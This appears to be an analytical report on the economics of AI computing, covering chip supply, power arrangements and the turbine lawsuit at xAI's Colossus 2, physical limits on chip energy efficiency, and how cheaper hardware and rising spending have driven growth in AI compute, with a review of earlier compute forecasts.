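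A rough check suggests that the range is still plausible. If Nvidia's 8.2 million GPUs in 2026 are each as fast as a B200, they equal about 18 million H100s. Growth of 50% a year would bring the total for 2026–2030 to about 240 million H100-equivalents, and growth of 150% a year to about 1.2 billion. Epoch AI assumed that one lab might own 10–40% of all chips and use 80% of those for training. Counting only Nvidia's chips, that lab would have 20–80 million H100-equivalents for training at the slower growth rate and 95–380 million at the faster one.

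The slower rate looks more likely towards the end of the decade. AI's share of advanced wafers can grow at most about eightfold, from 12% to 100%. After that, the number of wafers for AI can grow only as fast as foundries build new plants.

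## Electric power: the Colossus 2 data centre and the limits of efficiency

The electricity to run an accelerator for years costs little compared with the chip, but a large power supply can take years to arrange. Physics also sets a minimum on the energy each operation needs.

### The price of electricity

An accelerator that draws 1 kilowatt uses 35,040 kilowatt-hours over four years of continuous use. American industrial customers paid about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2023 (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). At that price the electricity costs $3,500. With 40% more for cooling and the rest of the server, the total is $4,900, or 12% of the price of a $40,000 accelerator. Ho and colleagues got a similar result for the H100, which cost $30,000 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years.

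A real data centre uses more power per chip than this, but it also costs more than its chips alone. The sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cost about $38 million per megawatt of IT power, which is the power used by the computing equipment, excluding cooling. Four years of electricity for that megawatt, including 40% extra for cooling, costs $4.9 million, or 13% of the investment.

Electricity makes up a larger share of the total cost when chips are cheaper. A GPU that sells for $40,000 costs Nvidia about $10,000 to supply, and at that price the $4,900 of electricity would add almost half to the cost of the chip. Companies that design their own chips get them at closer to the cost of supply than Nvidia's customers do. Electricity also matters more for old chips, because once an owner has paid for a chip, it is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity costs. By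 Zheng and colleagues' figures, the P100 of 2016 uses 32 times as much energy per 16-bit operation as the B200.

Electricity's share of the cost of computing has hardly changed for buyers of new Nvidia GPUs. Zheng and colleagues found that energy per operation fell by 31% a year, almost exactly as fast as the price per unit of computing speed.

### How xAI powered Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) tracks the data centre's construction using satellite images, company filings and estimates of how much heat its cooling equipment can remove. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to the peak 8-bit speed of one H100.

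| Date | Nvidia GPUs | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 239 | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 490 | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| February 2027 (projected) | – | 1,531 | 1,824,000 |

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its public share sale, says that the company brought the first 110,000 GPUs online in 91 days and the next 110,000 in 64, and cites an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. The 91 days must leave out much of the preparation, because crews began clearing land in February 2025, almost eight months before the first GPUs were running. The site also had an existing building. Even so, xAI went from clearing land to 946 megawatts in less than 16 months, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives about two years as the usual time for a site of this size.

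The local grid couldn't deliver enough electricity on xAI's schedule, according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. The company therefore set up trailer-mounted gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. The turbines, supported by large batteries, supply the data centre directly. By July 2026 they had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Colossus 2 needs up to about 1,320 megawatts including cooling, so this left some reserve, but not enough for the expansion planned for 2027.

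Epoch AI puts the cost of the site at $35.8 billion. This works out to $38 million per megawatt, the same as at other sites, so it probably reflects typical prices rather than xAI's actual spending. An early draft of SpaceX's filing gave only $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters, but that is about $5,000 per GPU, which can't include the GPUs themselves. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* uses this lower figure to conclude that SpaceX could recover its investment in less than a month, because Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing. At Epoch AI's estimate of $18.6 billion for the two clusters, Anthropic's payments would take 15 months to cover the investment, before any running costs.

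The 946 megawatts power GPUs with a combined peak of 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If the site sustained 40% of that peak for a year, it would perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. The *Trends in AI* page lists Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but 1.1 million fits the number of GPUs in SpaceX's filing. Each GPU accounts for 2.15 kilowatts of IT power, about twice what a B200 draws by itself, because the servers also contain CPUs, network equipment and power supplies.

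### The dispute over the turbines

In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permits. It considered them mobile, since they stood on trailers, and temporary, since each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. Its complaint describes at least 27 turbines, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The NAACP puts their potential emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, at roughly 1,700 tons a year.

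The number of turbines turned out to be much higher. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that emails from the regulator showed 59 without permits. Gaffney reports that the state counted 69 temporary turbines by July. Neighbours told Gaffney that constant noise keeps their children awake.

The US Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that cutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. On 19 October the court refused the department's request to end the case. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department can end the lawsuit. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She found that the regulator's opinion didn't bind the court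 and that federal rules don't count the plant as a mobile source.

The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, the penalties could reach $3.4 million a day. Cleanview, an energy-data firm that Gaffney cites, estimates that AI data centres can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt, or about $26–31 million a day for a site like Colossus 2. An order to switch off the turbines would therefore cost xAI far more than the fines. SpaceX's filing warns investors about this risk, but the company still plans to buy $2.8 billion of gas turbines over three years, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*.

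### Waiting for the grid

The same estimate explains why companies would rather build their own power plants than wait. Powering and cooling one megawatt of computing equipment for a year costs about $1.2 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company could pay double that for eight years, and the extra cost would still be less than the $10 million in revenue it would lose by opening a year late. This comparison somewhat overstates the cost of waiting, because revenue isn't profit and a company that waits can buy better chips.

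Uptime Intelligence has identified more than 350 announced campuses that would each need over 100 megawatts. North America accounts for 80% of the power planned in the 2025 proposals. The largest campuses would generate all their own electricity off the grid, while others would combine a grid connection with smaller generators on site, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). AI companies can also take over a site that already has a grid connection, as they have done with Bitcoin mines.

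Data centres now use 4–5% of US electricity. The Electric Power Research Institute, whose projection Gaffney cites, expects them to use 9–17% by 2030. This wide range makes it hard for utilities to know how much capacity to build.

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If chips do 55% more work per watt each year, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the power of the record site has to double about every 11 months to sustain that growth. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. On the recent trend, the record would be above 3,000 megawatts by then, so growth in computing capacity will probably slow unless chip efficiency improves faster.

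### Choosing chips when power is short

Epoch AI's latest figures show that computing capacity per megawatt varies considerably between data centres. In October 2026 New Carlisle, the Indiana site where Amazon runs its Trainium chips for Anthropic, overtook Colossus 2 in power, but it still has much less computing capacity.

| Site | Chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
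|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia Blackwell | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia Blackwell | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | 210 | 293,000 | 1,400 |

About a fifth of Epoch AI's power estimates are probably off by more than a factor of 1.4, so small differences in the table are unreliable. But the estimates for New Carlisle and Lake Mariner differ by more than that factor.

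A buyer with a fixed budget and plenty of electricity should choose the chip with the best performance per dollar. If power is limited, a chip with better performance per watt can be the better choice, even if it offers less performance per dollar. For example, a company with 100 megawatts might choose between two chips. Chip A costs $10,000, uses 1 kilowatt including its share of the cooling and other equipment, and does the work of one H100. Chip B costs $40,000, uses 2 kilowatts on the same basis, and does the work of three H100s. Chip A offers a third more performance per dollar, while chip B offers 50% more per watt. In this example, the work of one H100 earns $10,000 a year, close to what Cleanview's estimate implies for Colossus 2.

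| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that 100 megawatts can run | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Purchase cost | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Revenue over four years | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| Revenue minus purchase cost | $3 billion | $4 billion |

With unlimited power, the company could spend the $2 billion on 200,000 of chip A and earn $8 billion. With only 100 megawatts, it earns more from chip B, even though chip B costs a third more per unit of performance. A power shortage therefore helps Nvidia charge high prices for an efficient chip and makes it harder for a rival to compete on price alone.

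Buyers can't rely on specifications to compare chips' performance per watt. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that peak operations per watt don't predict how much energy a chip will use in a real service. Performance per watt depends on how many requests the chip handles together, how long the texts are and which number format the chip uses, according to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025).

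### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

A chip stores bits as electric charge. To change a bit, it charges or discharges a transistor and the wire connected to it. This uses energy, nearly all of which turns into heat. The energy is proportional to C × V², where C is the capacitance (how much charge the parts hold per volt) and V is the voltage. Smaller transistors have less capacitance, so each generation of chips needs less energy per operation. Lowering the voltage used to save even more, but today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects only a small drop to 0.6 volts, which would reduce the energy per operation by 27%.

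Wires have improved much less than transistors. Their capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre for at least 15 years, so the energy for moving a bit depends mostly on the distance. Ho and colleagues list typical energy costs per bit, which give these figures for a 16-bit number:

| Step | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | 0.15 |
| Moving the number across the chip | 9.6 |
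| Reading the number from main memory | 80 |

Reading one number from memory takes as much energy as about 530 operations. When a chip multiplies two large matrices, it does about 2,800 operations for each number it reads or writes, so memory adds only 0.03 picojoules per operation. When it generates text for a single user, it does about one operation per byte, so memory takes 40 picojoules per operation, roughly 270 times as much as the arithmetic.

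*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) estimates that whole systems use 10–100 picojoules per operation. The B200's specifications imply only 0.44 picojoules per operation at 16 bits, so the high figures must come from older chips or from workloads that move a lot of data.

### How far efficiency can still improve

Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the best efficiency that chips could reach with the present kind of transistor. They add up the energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them. With one wire per transistor, their model is

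E = N × (Q + C × L × V²)

- E is the energy of one 4-bit operation.
- N is the number of transistors that switch, between 30 and 3,000. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time, but a real chip also needs control circuits.
- Q is the energy lost when a transistor switches, between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules. Physics requires at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules to erase a bit at room temperature, and a reliable transistor needs 10 to 100 times as much.
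- C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, between a tenth of today's value and today's value.
- L is the length of wire per transistor, between 12.5 and 190 nanometres.
- V is the voltage, between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

The logarithmic midpoints of the ranges give about 10^-16 joules per operation, or 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. The mean is lower because a single bad value for the transistors or the wires can make the total energy large.

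Dividing the 4-bit result by 16 converts it to 16 bits, because a multiplier's energy use grows with the square of the number of bits. That gives a limit of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, about 130 times the 2.3 × 10^12 that the B200 reaches at its peak speed. The estimate's standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the range within one standard deviation is 26 to 640 times the B200's efficiency.

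The length of the gap, counted in years from the B200's release in 2024, would depend on the rate of improvement. The first two rates below come from Del Sozzo's and Zheng's teams. The third, cited by Ho and colleagues, is an older trend for 32-bit arithmetic.

| Remaining gap | 55% a year | 45% a year | 29% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 times | 7 years | 9 years | 13 years |
| 130 times | 11 years | 13 years | 19 years |
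| 640 times | 15 years | 17 years | 25 years |

Chips would reach the limit between 2035 and 2043 under the central estimate. The later date seems more likely, because the two faster rates include the one-time gain from tensor cores. Nvidia's B300 performs no more 16-bit operations per second than the B200 and uses about 11% more power. The tenfold gain that Bill Dally expects from better design would also cover only part of the 130-fold gap. The rest would have to come mainly from smaller transistors and lower voltages.

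The gap is larger at 4 bits, the format Ho and colleagues used for their estimate. The B300 does about 1.3 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, 1/370 of the limit. Real chips gain less from shorter numbers than dividing by 16 implies, partly because their control circuits and wires don't shrink as much as the multipliers.

The estimate is optimistic in one respect, since it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and leaves out the memory. It also doesn't apply to very different technologies, such as analog chips, optical connections or reversible circuits (which recover part of the energy instead of turning it all into heat).

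### A ceiling on performance per dollar

However cheap chips become, their owners will still have to pay for electricity. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses this to set an upper limit on performance per dollar:

FLOP per dollar = FLOP per joule × joules per dollar

GATE assumes that the price of electricity could fall from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. At 1 cent, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules, enough for roughly 10^24 FLOP at 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Spread over a ten-year chip life, that is 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, 100,000 times the 10^18 that the model assumes for an H100.

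However, this comparison sets a limit for 4-bit operations, 5 × 10^15, against an H100 figure for 16-bit operations. With the 16-bit limit of 3 × 10^14, the ceiling is only about 10^22, or 10,000 times the H100's figure. If electricity stays at 10 cents, the ceiling drops to 10^21. GATE's range of 10^21 to 10^25 includes both values, but its default is probably too high for 16-bit work.

GATE also limits the world's total computing to 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, because computers that used more than 1% of the solar energy reaching the Earth would produce too much heat. That limit is almost three billion times what Colossus 2 could do in a year at its peak 8-bit speed.

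## How much cheaper computing has added to AI compute, and how forecasts have used it

Higher spending on chips and better performance per dollar both increase AI compute, and their effects multiply:

growth in compute sold = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

A company that triples its budget while each dollar buys twice as much speed gets six times as much computing power.

### Splitting the growth since 2023

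For every quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI estimates how much buyers spent on each type of AI chip and how much performance a dollar bought. It measures performance in bit-operations per second and spending in constant 2025 dollars. Multiplying the two figures for each chip and adding up the results gives the compute sold in that quarter. Spending rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The table splits the growth, as calculated from Epoch AI's figures:

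| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Compute sold | Share due to cheaper computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | 7.1 times | 1.06 times | 7.6 times | 3% |
| Mid-2024 to late 2025 | 2.2 times | 2.4 times | 5.3 times | 52% |
| Whole period | 15.9 times | 2.5 times | 40 times | 25% |

The last column is based on the number of doublings, which is equivalent to comparing logarithms. Compute sold doubled 5.3 times over the whole period. Spending doubled four times and performance per dollar 1.3 times, so cheaper computing accounted for about a quarter of the growth.

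If performance per dollar had stayed at its early 2023 level, the $60.1 billion would have bought 60% less computing power. If spending had stayed at its old level instead, buyers would have got 94% less. These percentages overlap, so counting doublings is a fairer way to split the growth between performance per dollar and spending.

The sales figures behind the table are rough. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have ranges of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million to account for figures from Amazon, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Even doubling Trainium2 sales in late 2025 would leave the split at 25%, because Nvidia accounts for most of the totals.

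Errors in prices matter more. If the spending figures are right but chips in late 2025 cost 20% less than Epoch AI assumes, cheaper computing supplied 29% of the growth; if they cost 20% more, it supplied 21%. These prices leave out servers, networks and buildings. If those have become cheaper more slowly than chips, the share for a whole data centre is lower.

Two other sets of measurements give similar results. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar has therefore grown 1.43-fold a year, which accounts for 22% of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI also found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months, so computation per dollar accounts for 31% of the growth in their performance.

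### Why estimates of performance per dollar differ

In 2022 Epoch AI combined two older datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each GPU's 32-bit speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend. It then repeated the calculation for 16-bit speeds, for GPUs common in machine-learning research, and for the GPU with the best performance per dollar each month. The last row of the table shows Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, which covers purchases of 24 AI chips from 2023 to 2025.

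| Chips | Years to double | Range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 | 33% |
| 91 GPUs, 16-bit | 2.30 | 1.69–3.62 | 35% |
| 26 GPUs used in research | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 | 40% |
| 57 best GPUs of their month | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 | 26% |
| Average purchase, 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 1.4–2.3 | 49% |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the 2022 study and a 90% interval for the newer estimate.)

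The 2022 study estimated a doubling time of about 2.5 years and called anything below two years implausible. The newer estimate is 1.7 years, but it is for a different quantity.

Estimates differ partly in the number format they use. A GPU's ordinary 32-bit speed ignores its tensor cores. A 2019 study by Bergal, which Epoch AI cites, found a doubling time of 4.4 years for 32-bit speed, but only 1.8 years for a 16-bit operation that multiplies and adds in one step. Epoch AI didn't trust the faster figure because it rested on nine data points. Using the shortest format a chip supports counts gains well before most users benefit, because new formats have taken three to four years to come into wide use.

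Estimates of performance per dollar also depend on which prices they use. Epoch AI's newer estimate assumes that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, a dollar spent on the same chip bought 25% more performance in 2025 than in 2023. A study that uses only release prices would miss this gain. Epoch AI keeps the prices of all other chips fixed, so its estimate may also miss some later price cuts.

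Average performance per dollar across purchases can also be far below that of the best chips. In late 2025 the TPU v6e, priced at its cost to Google, offered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average purchase. The average improves only when buyers move to better chips, so it rises in spurts. It grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, because the H100, which most buyers were choosing, offered only about a quarter more performance per dollar than the A100. Sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules, lowered the average by 7% in mid-2024. Then buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and average performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year.

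All of these figures use peak speeds. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. For this kind of work, newer chips therefore brought a considerably larger gain than the increase in their peak speeds. The index is new, though, and other work may have gained less.

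### How much capacity there is

In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total computing power of AI chips sold by then at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. These chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling.

Estimates of how fast this capacity is growing have come down. With data up to January 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power sold per quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (range 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October 2026 it reported growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. The figures differ mainly because the earlier one includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold.

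Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The data end in July 2026, before Nvidia recorded any revenue from its Rubin chips. Google's TPU shipments are also growing quickly. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than a third of what all the companies in Epoch AI's data sold in the last quarter of 2025.

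If sales of computing power keep doubling every nine months, chips less than nine months old make up half of all the computing power ever sold. Changes in the price and speed of new chips therefore affect the total quickly, while retiring old chips has little effect on it.

If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, spending has to rise by only 68% a year for compute to grow 2.5-fold annually. Cheaper computing would then account for 44% of the growth, up from 25% in 2023 to 2025. This is only a guess for 2026, because the 49% comes from earlier years and memory has become much more expensive since.

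### OpenAI's trend and the replies to it

Forecasters have often extended trends like these into the future. The best-known example is OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself.

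OpenAI attributed this growth mainly to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Custom hardware such as GPUs and TPUs helped too, but less. OpenAI noted that computing power that doubled every two years would have grown only sevenfold over the same period. If performance per dollar grew at that rate, cheaper computing accounted for about 15% of the growth.

OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. Start-ups were promising much more efficient chips, and the hardware for the largest training runs still cost less than $10 million, compared with a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year.

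Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when the largest AI experiments would become too expensive to fund. Their compute was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the cost of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. In orders of magnitude per year, compute grew by 1.03 and performance per dollar by 0.08 to 0.25, so the cost of the largest experiment rose by 0.78 to 0.95.

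Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that a company might pay $20 billion for one experiment and that the US government might pay $200 billion, or 1% of national income.

| | Cost of computation falls tenfold in 12 years | Cost of computation falls tenfold in 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Years until an experiment costs $20 billion | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Years until an experiment costs $200 billion | 4.5 | 5.5 |

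(Carey's own figures are 7–9% higher because of a small slip in converting between years per power of ten and powers of ten per year.)

Chips that get cheaper three times as fast would therefore extend the trend by a year at most. Even a special chip that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add only three to four years, because almost no plausible improvement in hardware can keep up with spending that grows tenfold a year.

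The trend ended much sooner. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute of the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas OpenAI's trend would have meant about ten doublings. Carey's limits were upper bounds, so they allowed for an earlier end. But a lack of money can't have stopped the growth, since a single doubling from $10 million would only have brought the cost to $20 million, far below $20 billion. Researchers may have lacked the software to use that many chips, or a good enough reason to pay for them.

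Growth then resumed at about fivefold a year, well below OpenAI's trend of more than tenfold. If OpenAI's trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run at the end of 2026 would take about 9 × 10^32 FLOP. Colossus 2, running at 40% of its peak speed, would need about 60,000 years to complete that run.

Carey also asked when the trend would provide enough computation to simulate a human brain for 18 years. This would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, using a middle estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain, and Carey expected experiments of this size within 3.5 years if the trend held. They took longer to arrive, but Colossus 2 could now do that much computation in about two weeks. Reaching this amount is weak evidence of how capable the resulting AI would be, because estimates for the brain range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

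Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, objected to treating the trend as a sign that very capable AI was near. If compute had grown faster than people thought, each extra unit must have contributed less to progress than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain. Garfinkel compared this to drug research, where people see it as bad news that spending rises exponentially while progress stays steady. Garfinkel concluded that, by default, AI progress should slow down fairly soon and would seem disappointing.

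Garfinkel was right that the growth couldn't last, but progress in AI has not been disappointing. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year. Progress accelerated even though compute was growing more slowly than OpenAI's trend. New training methods explain part of the acceleration, so Garfinkel's point about the returns on compute alone may still be correct.

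### Cotra's assumption about hardware prices

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, known as *Biological anchors*, looked much further ahead. It estimated when AI developers could afford to train a model that might transform the economy, using the human brain as one guide to how much computation this would take. Cotra assumed that around 2025, computing speed per dollar would double every 2.5 years. This was faster than the trend Cotra saw for 2008 to 2018, when doubling took three to four years, but slower than Moore's law.

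Epoch AI's 2022 study found almost exactly the same figure, 2.46 years. The agreement is partly luck, because the study used 32-bit speeds and so missed most of the gain from tensor cores. The newer data, which allow a better test, show that performance per dollar for buyers rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2025. Cotra's assumption implies a 2.1-fold gain over that period, which is quite close for a hardware forecast made in 2020.

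A small error in the assumed growth rate of performance per dollar compounds over time, but forecasters have more to gain from predicting budgets well. Over ten years, Cotra's rate gives a 16-fold gain in performance per dollar, while growth of 49% a year gives a 54-fold gain, 3.4 times as much. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, so a forecaster who made this error for the whole decade would misjudge training compute by about one year's growth in spending.

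No company can raise its spending 3.5-fold a year for long without running out of money. Once spending growth slows, cheaper computing would account for a much larger part of the growth in AI compute.

Epoch AI has argued that compute growth will slow even before that, because larger projects take longer to prepare. AI developers used to rent a modest number of chips for each model. Later they had to order tens of thousands of GPUs, and now they need new data centres and chip factories. Investors who must wait longer to see whether a project pays off are likely to increase spending in smaller steps. The slower growth in chip sales since 2023 fits this argument, but it may just be a slowdown after a sudden boom.

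### Do cheaper chips cause the growth?

Splitting growth into spending and performance per dollar is accounting, and it doesn't show what caused either of them. Cheaper chips may lead companies to spend more, since they make new AI products profitable. A simple model of demand shows how much this could change the result:

compute bought = D × (performance per dollar)^ε

D stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the quality of AI models. The exponent ε, which economists call the price elasticity, describes how strongly buyers respond to price. At ε = 1, buyers spend the same amount of money whatever computing costs. At ε = 2, doubling performance per dollar makes them buy four times as much computing power, so they spend twice as much. Applied to the 2.5-fold gain since early 2023, the model gives:

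| ε | Growth in compute caused by cheaper chips | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 13% |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 25% |
| 2 | 6.4 times | 50% |
| 3 | 16 times | 75% |
| 4 | 41 times | all of it |

The 25% from the simple split is therefore correct as a measure of cause only if ε happens to be 1.

The timing of the growth suggests that ε was not very high. Spending rose sevenfold between early 2023 and mid-2024, while performance per dollar hardly changed. The success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 explains that rise much better than cheaper computing does. When chips then became much cheaper per unit of performance, spending growth slowed from a factor of 4.8 a year to 1.7.

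This evidence is weaker than it looks, because factories couldn't fill all the orders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output, measured in tokens, seems to be growing much faster than supply. If buyers can't get enough chips at the current price, their spending reflects how much the factories can make and is a poor guide to how much buyers would purchase at a lower price. In such a market, a better chip adds to AI compute mainly by getting more performance out of each wafer and each megawatt.

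Comparing quarters also misses the long-term effect of cheaper computing. ChatGPT ran on GPUs that had become affordable through many years of development, much of it funded by gamers. If neural networks had needed their own chips from the start, the boom of 2023 might have come much later. The split attributes almost none of that first year's growth to cheaper computing, but without earlier progress in chips there might have been no suitable hardware to buy.

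Spending also affects performance per dollar. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in fiscal 2023 to $115.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and AI companies keep adding to it. Anthropic's spending on computing grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This money pays for new chips, but it takes a few years to affect performance per dollar. Much of the design work on Blackwell, which reached customers in late 2024, must have come before AI revenue took off. Gaming still brought in 46% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2022 and 34% in fiscal 2023, so gamers probably helped pay for the chips behind the large gain of 2025.

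In the short run, AI demand lowers performance per dollar because it lets Nvidia charge high prices and drives up the cost of memory. *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, includes a slower effect that improves hardware. Investment pays for chips and hardware research, better AI raises economic output, and part of that output goes into more chips and research. In a model like this, it is hard to separate growth due to spending from growth due to better hardware, because each increases the other.

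Google's and Amazon's custom chips have had little direct effect on average performance per dollar so far. From early 2023 to late 2025, performance per dollar rose about 2.8-fold for the main Nvidia chips and 2.5-fold for all chips. The overall gain was smaller because TPUs were already in the early figures, when their lead over Nvidia's chips was larger. In late 2025, all the chips in the data apart from Nvidia's main ones raised the average by only 9%, even with TPUs and Trainium priced near cost. Most of the recent gain therefore came from new generations of Nvidia GPUs. Custom chips may also have stopped Nvidia from charging more, but nobody has measured that.

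Better evidence would come from price changes that AI demand didn't cause. The surge in memory prices is a poor test, because AI companies caused much of it. The release of a new chip generation is more useful, since its timing depends largely on design work that began years earlier. If buyers respond strongly to price, their spending should rise faster than before once the new chips are available in quantity. Spending grew by 9% in the first quarter of 2025 and 2% in the second, while Blackwell was replacing earlier chips, compared with about 20% a quarter in mid-2024. That is evidence against a strong response, but only if supply wasn't limiting spending. Data on unfilled orders could show whether it was.

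To find out who paid for better chips, researchers would need Nvidia's design spending by chip and year, and the profits of each business at the time. Nvidia publishes only company-wide research spending.
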